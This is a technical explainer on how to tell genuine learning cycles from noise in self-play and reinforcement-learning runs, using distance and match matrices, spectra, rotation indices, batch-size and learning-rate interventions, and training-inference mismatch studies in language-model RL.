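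Self-play works well if a policy that beats the latest version also beats all earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. Testing against a frozen opponent gives a consistent measure of progress, but only against that opponent. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) compared two training methods on a card game, using ten matched pairs of runs. Policies from both methods improved against a frozen earlier policy, but when they played each other, the result kept swinging around zero.

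### Distances between saved policies

The most direct way to check whether a run has returned to earlier behaviour is to compare every checkpoint with every other. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) defines a suitable distance between two policies. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities in each state, averaged over a fixed set of states. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action.

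These distances form a square matrix, with the checkpoints in order along both sides. The diagonal is zero because it holds each policy's distance from itself. If the policy returns to its earlier behaviour every 60 steps, the matrix has stripes of low values parallel to the diagonal, 60 steps, 120 steps and so on away from it.

Noise produces a different pattern, for which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) work out two baselines in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. In a random walk, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the walk is constantly pulled towards a minimum, its distance from the start levels off. With very many parameters, the walk then stays at a nearly fixed distance from the minimum and practically never returns to it.

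The table gives the typical straight-line distance between two checkpoints for these baselines, for an exact cycle, and for the noise-sustained cycle of the earlier toy model, which turns 6 degrees and shrinks by 1% each step. One unit is the typical distance from the centre, and the random walk takes steps of 0.1 units.

| Movement | 30 steps apart | 60 steps | 90 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
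| Exact cycle of 60 steps | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Noise-sustained cycle | 1.87 | 0.95 | 1.68 | 1.18 |
| Noise with a pull inwards and no rotation | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| Random walk | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

Only the top two rows fall again after rising. In the noise-sustained cycle, the stripes fade as the gap grows. This doesn't prove that the centre is stable, because noise also makes the timing of a true limit cycle irregular.

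Unrelated fluctuations can hide the stripes. Suppose a policy moves around a circle of radius 1 while its other parameters fluctuate at a typical distance of 3 from their own average. The distance between two checkpoints is then 4.69 after half a turn and still 4.24 after a whole turn. It is therefore better to compare action probabilities in relevant states than to compare all of a network's weights.

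### Matches between saved policies

In a game, the checkpoints can also play each other. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues used PPO to train agents on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which players remember the last three rounds. They saved the policy after each of 100 updates and had every pair of saved policies play 30 games.

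When the agent trained only against its current copy, each policy beat its immediate predecessors but alternately won and lost against older and newer versions. Nearly every policy beat most of the earlier ones when the agent trained against opponents drawn evenly from its whole history. The matrices come from one run per method, which the researchers describe as representative. Both methods used the same game and learning algorithm, so the choice of opponents seems to explain the difference.

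Single upsets in such a matrix are weak evidence. If all 100 policies were equally strong, one side would still win at least 21 of the 30 games in about 210 of the 4,950 pairs. Any three equally strong policies would also appear to form a loop a quarter of the time, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, or the reverse. Averaging the later policy's win rate over all pairs with the same gap is more reliable. At a gap of ten checkpoints there are 90 pairs and 2,700 games, which cuts the margin of error from 18 points to about 2. If the policies cycle regularly, this average alternates between above and below 50% as the gap grows.

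Playing more games per pair also helps. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) trained agents to play simulated badminton and tested checkpoints on 200 rallies per pair, with an error of about 7 percentage points. Parts of the matrix still did not fit steady improvement. Ding interprets them as the result of matchups between styles, and as a possible sign that "beats" may not be a consistent ranking. Ding also gives each checkpoint a single rating, which cannot show a cycle for the same reason that a single reward cannot represent cyclic preferences.

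A later policy may lose to an earlier one without any cycling, because the agent forgot something or drifted. Cartlidge and Bullock show that these cases are hard to tell from cycling by eye. Regular cycles produce diagonal bands in the match matrix, but irregular cycles and random drift both produce a tartan-like patchwork. Of the 22 published matrices they found, ten were tartan, eight showed progress, four showed no progress and none had regular bands.

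Even a regular cycle can be faint. In one of Cartlidge and Bullock's simulations of rock-paper-scissors, two populations of 20 players cycled about every 40 generations, but the bands became clear only after the researchers blurred the image and traced its edges, using settings chosen by trial and error. A filter tuned this way may also find bands in noise, so it should first be tested on a matrix from simulated drift. As a simpler check, the researchers marked each generation in which the best player in one population chose paper more than 66% of the time, or the best player in the other chose rock that often. The marks repeated in a regular sequence.

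### Autocorrelation and power spectra

A series of one number recorded at each checkpoint, such as the probability of playing rock or the entropy of a language model's answers, can be enough to detect a cycle in the policy. *Autocorrelation* is the correlation between the series and a copy of itself shifted by a given number of checkpoints. The *power spectrum* splits the variance of the series by frequency. A cycle makes the autocorrelation rise again after each full period and gives the spectrum a peak at the matching frequency.

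If the values at different checkpoints are independent noise, the autocorrelation is near zero and the spectrum is flat on average. In any single spectrum, though, power varies widely between frequencies. A series of 500 checkpoints has about 250 frequencies, and the strongest typically has six times the average power. In such a series, noise produces a peak higher than about 8.5 times the average less than 5% of the time.

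A random walk is more misleading because most of its variance lies in slow waves. By the formula of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, the share of the component with k half-waves over the whole run is

6 / (π²k²)

The share is 61% for a single half-wave and 15% for one full wave, so a policy that swings once or twice over a whole run gives no evidence of a cycle. An inward pull flattens the low-frequency end of the spectrum but does not create a peak elsewhere. Evidence of a cycle would therefore be a peak at a period that the run has repeated many times.

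The measured period also depends on which series is analysed and how often checkpoints are saved. In matching pennies, the payoff oscillates twice in each cycle of the policies, so a spectrum of the reward would give half the true period. The iterated preference training described earlier can complete a cycle every six rounds. If a team saved only every fifth round, each saved policy would appear to have moved 60 degrees backwards from the last, and the cycle would seem to take 30 rounds and run in the wrong direction.

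### Counting turns

None of these measurements uses the fact that a cycle has a direction. The *cycle rotation index*, which the economists Cason, Friedman and Hopkins developed for experiments with people, does. The calculation has four steps:

1. Plot two quantities that describe the policy against each other, one point per checkpoint.
2. Choose a centre, such as the equilibrium, and draw a line from it to the edge of the plot.
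3. Count how often the path crosses the line in each direction.
4. Divide the difference between the two counts by their total.

The result is 1 or −1 if every crossing goes the same way and 0 if the two directions balance.

This example uses ten invented checkpoints from matching pennies. The centre is the equilibrium, where both players show heads half the time, and the line runs straight down from it. Gradient learning moves the players clockwise around the centre, so a forward crossing goes from right to left.

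| Checkpoint | Matcher's probability of heads | Opponent's probability of heads | Crossing since the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | None |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Forward |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | None |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | None (passes above the centre) |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Forward |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Backward |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Forward |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | None |

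The path makes three forward crossings and one backward crossing, so the index is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The net count is 2, but the path makes 1.7 turns.

Noise without a preferred direction gives an index of 0 on average, but the index of a short run can be far from 0. Four fair coin tosses split three to one or more unevenly 62% of the time, so this path is not convincing evidence of a preferred direction. Crossings are also not independent, because a path that hovers near the line crosses it back and forth. These repeated crossings cancel out in the net count but lower the index, and saving checkpoints more often can add more of them. Net turns per step are therefore worth reporting alongside the index.

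### Tests on people playing rock-paper-scissors

*Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (Xu, Zhou and Wang, 2013) tested whether this kind of counting can find a weak cycle in very noisy behaviour. Twelve groups of six students each played 300 rounds. A computer paired the players at random in every round, and each player saw only the result of their own game. The researchers plotted the shares of rock, paper and scissors in each group and counted turns around the point where all three are equal.

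The groups made 0.029 ± 0.009 net turns per round, or about one turn every 35 rounds. The average choices were close to the equilibrium, at 36% rock, 32% paper and 32% scissors, so they would not have revealed the cycle. Individual groups ranged from 25 net turns in the expected direction to 5 in the opposite one, and three of the twelve had a negative count. Even with all twelve groups together, the rotation became statistically significant only after about 150 rounds, so a short record from a single group could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

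In *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?*, Xu and Wang (2012) calculated the index for the same groups. On average, a group crossed the line about 29 times in the expected direction and 20 times in the other, and the mean index was 0.17 ± 0.04. A real tendency to rotate can therefore produce an index much closer to 0 than to 1.

The result can also depend on how crossings are counted. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins found no clear cycles in a stable variant of the game when people chose simultaneously in separate rounds. Wang, Zhu and Xu, in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, found two errors in the program used to get that result. The program used the midpoint of a step to decide whether the step crossed the line, when it should have used the point of crossing. It also ignored steps that began or ended exactly on the line,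 which should count as half a crossing.

Correcting these errors did not change the conclusion when the line started at the equilibrium. The p-value was 0.75 for the version in which players chose a single action. Wang and colleagues then moved the start of the line to a point near the players' actual average. The old rule then gave p = 0.173, and the corrected rule gave p = 0.028. The result was therefore significant only with both the corrected rule and the new starting point.

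The new centre is reasonable, because people circle their actual average if it differs from the equilibrium. But this version had only six groups, and the researchers found the centre by scanning the whole range of strategies, which makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. A team measuring a training run can avoid this by choosing the centre and the line before it starts counting.

Predicting the speed of rotation is a harder test than predicting its direction. Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2 × 2 games*, counted turns in 108 groups that played twelve games similar to matching pennies. The average rotation was in the predicted direction in every game and was statistically significant in eleven. Its speed ranged from 0.007 to 0.060 turns per round and was generally higher in games where the theory predicted faster rotation.

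A policy with more than two adjustable probabilities can rotate in many planes. Wang and Yao (2021), in *Human Social Cycling Spectrum*, studied a game with four actions per player, whose eight action frequencies form 28 pairs. For each pair they measured *angular momentum*, which reflects how fast the path sweeps out area around the centre. Measuring it doesn't require a reference line. The theory predicted four strengths of rotation in the ratio 9:3:1:0, and they report that pattern in the data. Without such a prediction, searching 28 planes at the 5% significance level would produce one or two false alarms on average from noise alone.

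### Policy churn

Rapid change in a policy is not evidence of a cycle. Schaul and colleagues measured policy churn in two deep value-based agents that learn Atari games. A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for a DQN variant and about 6% for the other agent. Over the ten million updates of a typical DQN run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. Late in training, when scores no longer changed, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

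More than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of DQN, estimated how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. Their median estimate was 1,000, but the measured figure was about one.

Churn resembles policy oscillation, but Schaul and colleagues think oscillation is an unlikely cause. In the small problems described earlier, policies oscillate because the agent cannot represent the values of different states separately. The Atari networks should be large enough to do so, and deeper or wider networks churned more. In Young and Sutton's experiments, by contrast, oscillation disappeared when they gave a small network more units.

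Other experiments further weaken the case for oscillation. Churn stayed high when the researchers fixed the distribution of the training data, and also when they replaced the self-referring targets with actual returns. Policy oscillation needs each new policy to change what the agent learns next, and these experiments removed most of that feedback. Churn dropped sharply only when a linear function replaced the deep network. The researchers favour the explanation that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. Scores can stay steady because many of the switches are between equally good actions.

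These arguments concern the main cause of churn, so there could still be a slower cycle underneath it. Churn would make such a cycle hard to find with a distance matrix of greedy actions. Suppose each state has two actions and a random 10% of states switch greedy actions at every update. Two policies ten updates apart then differ in about 45% of states, and policies further apart differ in about half, so checkpoints saved thousands of updates apart would all look equally distant. Estimated action values are a better basis for the matrix because they may change little when two nearly equal actions swap places.

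### Smooth arcs from a random walk

Researchers often draw a training run as a path in two dimensions with the help of *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the parameters varied most. In a run with many parameters, the result can be a smooth curve even if the movement was entirely random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that, in a long random walk with many more dimensions than steps, the position along the kth component follows

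cos(πkt / n)

where t is the current step and n the total number of steps. They confirmed this with 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. The first component moves steadily from one end to the other, the second goes down and comes back, and a plot of one against the other is a clean arc.

The higher components can even produce a false rotation. If we plot the second component against the third, the formula gives a path that makes one and a quarter turns around the centre without reversing. The cycle rotation index would be 1 or −1, although the movement has no preferred direction. This happens because the axes are chosen after seeing the run, and the analysis picks the directions in which the walk happens to look smoothest. The index is reliable only for quantities chosen in advance, such as particular action probabilities.

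*The Ladder in Chaos* (2023) found that in deep reinforcement learning, the policy's parameters moved almost steadily along their main direction but oscillated like harmonic waves in the others, with higher frequencies in the less important directions. The paper calls for a theoretical explanation and suggests a link to how value functions learn. A random walk produces the same sequence of waves, so the pattern is not evidence of a cycle, but it does not prove that the movement was random either.

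Such plots are still useful if other evidence supports them. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns about the same artefact in its own training plots. It treats one trend as meaningful only because a separate measurement, the model's loss on unfamiliar data, showed the same trend.

### Rotation around a stable centre

Even a correctly calculated rotation index from a long run does not prove that the system would cycle without noise. In the toy model, noise sustains a cycle that makes about one net turn per 60 steps, because the mean update turns every random displacement in the same direction. A 3,000-step run would contain about 50 turns.

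The rock-paper-scissors experiment may be a case of this. Xu and colleagues explained their data with a model in which each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its average payoff against the group's last choices). With β ≈ 0.20, the model reproduced the observed speed of rotation. With a β this small and no randomness in the choices, one round would turn any small displacement from the equilibrium by 90 degrees and shrink it to about 12% of its size, so it would practically vanish within three rounds. In this model, the cycles exist only because the random choices of six people keep moving the group off the equilibrium. The good fit does not prove that people follow this rule, since other models also predict rotation in the same direction.

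Net rotation rules out noise that has no preferred direction, but a noise-sustained cycle and a limit cycle can have the same index, the same peak in the spectrum and similar stripes in the distance matrix. Telling them apart requires changing the noise and checking whether the swings change size.

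## Experiments that change the noise or remove a suspected cause

A researcher who controls a training run can reduce the noise to see whether the movement depends on it, or remove a suspected cause to see whether the failure still occurs. These interventions are the strongest practical test for a large system whose mean update nobody can write down. Their weakness is that a change meant to affect one thing usually affects others too.

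### Rock-paper-scissors in batches

Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, studied a model in which one number, N, controls the noise and nothing else. Two players learn rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Each player keeps a score for each move and chooses a move with probability proportional to exp(Γ × its score). Both keep their policies fixed for N rounds, then update all three scores:

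new score = (1 − λ) · old score + average payoff the move would have earned in those N rounds

Γ sets how sharply the players react, and λ is the rate at which they forget. Each player observes only N moves sampled from the opponent's policy, so a smaller N makes the update noisier but doesn't alter the average change in the scores.

The centre of this game is the point where both players choose each move a third of the time. Suppose the players are slightly away from it. A noise-free update keeps a fraction 1 − λ of their joint displacement and adds a piece at right angles to it that is Γ/√3 times as long. The eigenvalues at the centre are therefore 1 − λ ± iΓ/√3, and by Pythagoras each update multiplies the distance from the centre by

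√((1 − λ)² + Γ²/3)

At Γ = 0.1, this factor is below 1 once λ exceeds about 0.0017. Players who never forget (λ = 0) have a factor of 1.0017, so their distance from the centre doubles about every 420 updates, however large N is. They drift outward until each plays almost only one move at any given time.

At λ = 0.01 the factor is 0.9917, so the centre is stable. A disturbance takes about 120 updates to shrink to 37% of its size and about 108 to make a full turn. It completes a turn before it fades, and sampling errors keep starting new disturbances. In Galla's simulations with N = 10, the players kept cycling around a point where noise-free learning would have settled.

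The formula for the rotating point, s / √(1 − r²), also gives the width of this cycle. The payoff of a single move against a random opponent has a variance of 2/3, and near the centre a change in a move's score changes its probability by Γ/3 times that amount. The kick per update is therefore s = (Γ/3) · √(2/3) / √N, or 0.027/√N. With r = 0.9917, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.21/√N for the probability of playing rock.

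| N | Spread of rock's probability in Galla's model | Spread if a limit cycle caused the same swing at N = 10 | Rounds per turn in Galla's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 points | 6.7 points | 1,080 |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 6.7 points | 10,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 points | 6.7 points | 108,000 |

A hundredfold increase in data per update thus cuts a noise-sustained cycle to a tenth of its size and leaves an ideal limit cycle unchanged. A cycle takes the same number of updates at every N, so larger batches need more data to complete one, as the last column shows. A comparison at equal numbers of rounds would therefore give the large batch too few updates to complete a cycle.

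Galla confirmed the scaling in simulations of another game, the prisoner's dilemma, with N = 10, 100 and 1,000. In models of evolution, population size plays the same role as N. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) found that noise sustains cycles between cooperation and defection in finite populations.

The timing of the swings gives a second prediction. In Galla's model at λ = 0.01, the correlation of rock's probability with itself one turn later is 0.41 for every N, because disturbances fade at a rate that does not depend on the noise. A limit cycle, however, becomes more regular as the noise falls. *How limit cycles and quasi-cycles are related in systems with intrinsic noise* shows that the dynamics pull the system back when noise pushes it off the loop but do not correct a push along it, so timing errors add up like a random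 walk. With ten times the data per update, a limit cycle should therefore stay regular for about ten times as many updates.

One learning program can produce both kinds of cycle. *Learning to play public good games* applies the same rule to a game in which three players each contribute to a common pot, take from it without contributing, or stay out. At a sensitivity of 0.1, noise-free learning settles when λ is 0.001 and enters a limit cycle when λ is 0.0001. Noise-free learning also settles when λ is 0.005, but adding sampling noise produces visible cycles. The square-root rule is less accurate near the boundary between settling and cycling, and holds there only with larger batches.

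A more serious exception comes from systems that stay near a stable state until a large enough push sends them on a long excursion. Muratov, Vanden-Eijnden and E simulated a chemical reaction of this type in *Noise-driven transition to quasi-deterministic limit cycle dynamics in excitable systems*. Moderate noise triggered excursions at nearly regular intervals over a tenfold range of noise variance. The paper's formulas imply that reducing the noise within that range makes the excursions somewhat larger. Well below the range, they become rare and irregular. Someone testing only two batch sizes could therefore mistake such a noise-driven cycle for a limit cycle. Testing several widely spaced sizes and recording the period as well as the width reduces this risk, because the interval between excursions depends on the noise.

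### When a larger batch changes the algorithm

Galla's players update the scores of all three moves, including those they did not play. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the action just taken, so a larger batch can change the mean update itself.

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, ran two Q-learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.8. One run, which started with cooperation probabilities of 50% and 48%, seemed to settle but began to oscillate after about 70,000 steps. Another started at 90% and 70% and looked like stable cooperation for about two million steps before it ended in the same oscillation. When the learners instead collect an infinite batch before each update, they settle within a few hundred updates, each cooperating about 23% of the time.

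Noise did not cause the oscillation, even though larger batches made it vanish. Goll and colleagues calculated the mean of the original one-step update and found a true limit cycle for discount factors above about 0.75. Below that value, the noise-free dynamics spiral into a stable point.

The difference comes from how often the learner updates each action's estimated value. A learner that cooperates 1% of the time updates its estimate for cooperation about once in 100 steps. That estimate lags behind the opponent's behaviour, and the lag drives the cycle. The batch version divides the summed errors for an action by the number of times the learner took that action, so the estimates for rare and common actions adjust equally fast and the lag disappears. Dividing by the total number of rounds instead would keep the original mean update and remove only the noise.

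*Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) derives noise-free equations by taking the batch size to infinity. Goll and colleagues point out that these equations describe the batch algorithm, not the one-step algorithm. A similar caution applies to GRPO if a team enlarges the batch by sampling more answers per question instead of adding more questions.

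A larger batch often changes the effective learning rate as well. Some teams deliberately raise the learning rate when they enlarge the batch. Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, raises the effective rate automatically, because it divides the average gradient by the gradient's recent root-mean-square size, which shrinks as the noise falls. Suppose the noise in one parameter's gradient is ten times its mean. With 16 times the data, the noise is only 2.5 times the mean, and the average step in the right direction becomes 3.7 times as long. In the rotating-point model, tripling the learning rate made a stable system unstable, so a batch test with Adam could create the cycle it was meant to rule out. To remove most of this confound, experimenters can record the average step length and lower the learning rate until the step length matches that of the original run.

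### Smaller and shrinking steps

A smaller constant learning rate also reduces the effect of noise, because each step averages over more of the past. Unlike a larger batch, it also removes cycles caused by overshooting, so comparing the two is useful.

| Change | Noise around a stable point | Limit cycle that persists at small steps | Overshoot from large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the data per update | Swing falls to about 32% | Same size, more regular | Continues |
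| A tenth of the learning rate | Swing falls to about 32%; period about ten times as long | Same size; period about ten times as long | Stops if the steps are now small enough |
| Learning rate that shrinks on a suitable schedule | Swing dies out | Continues, ever more slowly | Stops |

In Galla's model, lowering the learning rate means multiplying Γ and λ by the same factor. Halving both at λ = 0.01 and N = 10 cuts the spread of rock's probability from 6.7 to 4.5 points and doubles the length of a turn. At λ = 0.001, the centre is unstable and no amount of data makes the players settle, but halving both rates makes the centre stable. A swing that stops at a smaller learning rate may therefore have come from noise or from overshooting, and only a batch test at the original learning rate can separate the two. A steadier run doesn't prove that either was the cause, since learning-rate decay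 can also help runs with training-inference mismatch (see the discussion of tuning).

The theory is clearest for a learning rate that shrinks towards zero while the sum of all the steps stays infinite. The small late steps average out the noise, and the infinite sum means the parameters can still travel any distance. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of two-player methods, runs with such a schedule end up in sets that the noise-free dynamics allow, and avoid the unstable ones. Some of the attracting sets contain no stationary point of the problem. An oscillation that persists under such a schedule is therefore strong evidence of a structural fault.

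A swing that stops is weaker evidence, because many learning-rate schedules would stop any run. If the learning rate falls by 0.1% at every step, the learning rates sum to only 1,000 times the first one, however long the run. This problem also affects schedules that formally meet the condition. In the earlier xy game, a full turn takes a summed learning rate of about 6.3. With a learning rate of 1/t at step t, the sum over a million steps is about 14, or just over two turns, and each further turn takes more than 500 times as many steps as the whole run so far. With 1/t^0.6, a million steps complete about 100 turns. Plotting the policy against the summed learning rate instead of the step count makes a slowing cycle visible again.

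### Restarts and exact repeats

Restarting from one checkpoint with new seeds can show when runs split into two groups, and also whether a collapse came from bad luck. Suppose a run collapsed 500 updates after a checkpoint. If ten restarts from that checkpoint all collapse at about the same time, an unlucky batch after the checkpoint did not cause the collapse. Earlier noise may still have pushed the run into a region where collapse was likely, and restarts from an earlier checkpoint can test this. If only two of the ten collapse, chance after the checkpoint affected whether the run collapsed.

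For a cycle, the average over the restarts is more informative. In Galla's model at λ = 0.01, copies restarted from a checkpoint where rock's probability is 10 points above a third average about 4 points above it after one turn of the cycle and less than 2 after two. On a limit cycle, they would all come back to about 10. Noise eventually puts copies on a limit cycle out of step too, so their average also fades, but a larger batch delays this fading, which it does not do for a noise-sustained cycle.

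The restart must restore everything that affects the next update, including the optimiser's stored momentum and any buffer of past experience. Otherwise the restart disturbs the run, and a dip shared by the restarted runs just afterwards would look as though the training state at the checkpoint had caused it.

If exact repeats of a run with the same seed differ, the setup has some uncontrolled source of chance or delay. If they match, as they did for the flying robot of Haridevan and colleagues, the researcher can replay a collapse as often as needed and record more detail each time. Comparing single runs with and without an intervention is still unreliable, because even a tiny change can make two runs with the same seed drift apart, as rounding differences did on Breakout.

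### Freezing and averaging

Freezing one part of a learning loop shows whether the failure depends on that part changing. In matching pennies, a matcher whose opponent is frozen at 60% heads learns to always play heads. The rotation stops because the matcher's objective is now fixed. If an agent keeps oscillating against a frozen opponent, mutual adaptation cannot be the cause, which leaves noise, a fault in the value estimates, or a bug.

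Freezing one player does not distinguish a limit cycle from a cycle sustained by noise. In Galla's model, the players circle the centre because each responds to the other, whether or not the centre is stable, so freezing one would stop the circling in both cases.

A frozen part can also move the point where the run settles. Sanders and colleagues studied matching pennies with a *lagging anchor*, an average of a player's own past policies that pulls on the current one. A moving anchor can stabilize the equilibrium without shifting it, but one frozen at its starting point permanently biases the policy. Suppose both players follow exact gradients, the anchors pull as strongly as the game does, and the anchors are frozen at 70% heads for the matcher and 50% for the opponent. The players then settle at 60% and 40% heads, so the learning curve is steady even though neither player is at the equilibrium.

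The same trade-off applies in RLHF. A frozen reward model gives the policy a fixed objective, but becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was fitted to. Freezing the reference may not stop the rotation. In the iterated preference training described earlier, strong updates caused it even with a fixed reference, because the policy still competed against its own answers. Freezing the source of those answers as well would break this feedback loop.

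Averaging policies does little to identify the cause of a swing, because it cancels both noise and regular cycles. If the average policy performs much better than the latest one, the run is moving around a good policy. In Young and Sutton's oscillating problem, by contrast, the average of the two alternating policies earns 1 out of a possible 2, so neither averaging nor more data would fix the run.

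### Two programs with the same weights

For language models, researchers have almost completely removed one suspected cause, training-inference mismatch. This mismatch arises because most systems generate answers with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute the updates with a separate training engine.

Computer arithmetic rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary single precision, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The two engines add up long lists of numbers in different orders, and the order can also change with the number of answers an engine processes at once. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites a finding that rounding errors in the common number format BF16 build up as a model generates text, and that using the more precise FP16 in both engines greatly reduces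 the disagreement between them.

The consequences depend on the kind of model. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. A tiny rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert, which affects all later layers. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw outputs of two engines. The differences were small and bounded for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Most were equally small for a mixture-of-experts model, but a few were very large, especially where the engines chose different experts in many layers.

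The effect also depends on how confident the model is. If p is the training engine's probability for the chosen token and ε is the difference between the engines in log-odds, Yu and colleagues show that the ratio of the two probabilities is

p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

With ε = 1, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.5 for a token with p = 0.1. The typical size of ε varied by less than a factor of two across all confidence levels, so the same numerical disagreement changes the ratio far more for uncertain tokens.

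*LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that collapse often began when the sampling and training engines assigned very different probabilities to a few tokens, or even one. Such a token could have a probability above 40% in the sampling engine and only 1% in the training engine, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the answer differed by about 0.1 percentage points.

This example also shows why the mismatch changes the mean update rather than adding sampling noise. The sampling engine would write that token in 40% of such cases, and the training engine would treat it as a rare choice every time. Collecting a million more answers would give a more precise estimate of the 40% but would not remove the mismatch.

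### Removing only the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested this cause by removing it. The researchers built VeXact, an inference engine that uses the same model code as the training engine and always adds numbers in the same order, so the two engines give bit-identical probabilities. The VeXact and vLLM runs used the same model, data and training settings.

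The first comparison used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch. This removed two other possible causes, data that grow stale over several updates and PPO's limit on the probability ratio. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, was trained on mathematics problems. With vLLM, it improved at first but declined after step 280, and its reward on validation problems from a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

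The next experiments used GRPO on the small dense model, with several updates per batch. GRPO needs the probability that each token had when the model wrote it. A system can take this number from the inference engine's records or have the training engine recompute it. Both versions failed with vLLM:

| Source of the old probability | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact (both sources agree) | Stayed around 0.93 |
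| Recomputed by the training engine | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero by about step 1,665 |
| Recorded by vLLM | Fell to about 0.4 without a further collapse |

Teams often monitor the *KL divergence*, a measure of the distance between the new and the old policy, as a warning signal. In the version with recomputed probabilities, it stayed nearly flat over the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Both probabilities in the calculation came from the training engine, so it did not include the disagreement with vLLM. In the version with recorded probabilities, the monitored values did rise.

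The researchers then separated tokens with positive advantages from those with negative ones. Recomputing the probabilities shifted the contributions to the loss more for tokens with negative advantages. Harmless noise would have affected both groups alike, so the mismatch acted as a systematic bias.

Using recorded probabilities corrects the ratio, but the training engine still computes the gradient. An update can therefore raise a token's probability in the training engine without raising it in the engine that generates the answers. In a small check over the first ten steps of another mathematics task, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none when VeXact was used.

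The mixture-of-experts result comes from one seed. VeXact and vLLM generate different answers even with identical settings, so the two runs also differed by chance. If the engine made no difference and every run had the same chance of collapsing, a pair in which only the vLLM run collapses would occur at most a quarter of the time. The GRPO experiment on the small model is stronger evidence because the researchers repeated it with two more seeds and reached the same conclusion. Under the same assumptions, three such pairs would occur at most once in 64 times. Experiments with a third model, Llama-3.2-1B, and a second set of training problems also supported the result. All the tasks were mathematical, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

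The researchers also reduced the mismatch in a different way. They kept vLLM but capped the weight of tokens on which the engines differed and discarded answers where the total difference was too large. The results came close to those of the VeXact run. Because two interventions with different side effects led to similar improvements, it is less likely that some other feature of VeXact was responsible.

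Correcting every token by the exact ratio of the two probabilities would give a result that is harder to interpret. It removes the bias in each token's probability but adds noise, because a few ratios are enormous. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that this correction made their bound on the error from noise more than 20 times as large. If a run still collapsed, the added noise could be the reason, so the result would not rule out the mismatch as the cause of the original collapse.

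### Repairing the cause without replacing the engine

Building an exact engine takes a lot of work, so a team may first want to know where its two engines diverge. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes such a search in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 43 layers. The team ran the same saved text through both engines, looked for the layer where the difference grew most, and then gave both versions of that layer identical input. If the outputs still differed, the fault was inside the layer, and the team repeated the search on its parts. Otherwise, the layer was only amplifying an earlier difference.

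The search found two errors. The engines applied a limit on the experts' internal signals inconsistently, and they loaded one of the router's settings at different levels of precision. The reward had collapsed around step 130 before the repair, but afterward it rose steadily over all 150 updates.

The repair reduced the average difference in log-probability by only about a third, from 0.60 to 0.40, on the 400 token positions with the worst disagreement. The result is consistent with the two errors causing the collapse, but the stable run continued for only about 20 updates past the point where the other failed, so the repair may only have delayed a collapse. *LongCat-Next* found that some fixes delayed the failure by only a few steps. In the GRPO experiment with recomputed probabilities, the reward fell once and partly recovered before the final collapse began after about step 1,610.

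## Reports from language-model training

Few teams can rebuild an inference engine to test one suspected cause, as VeXact did. Most publish test scores from before and after training, or the curve of a single run that went wrong. These reports vary in how well they separate a structural fault from chance. The simplest kind, a claimed gain on a mathematics test, has often failed to hold up.

### Gains that disappear on a second test

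A language model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so the same weights give different scores on repeated tests. The *evaluation seed* is the number that determines these random choices. It doesn't affect training, so the spread in scores it causes is evaluation noise.

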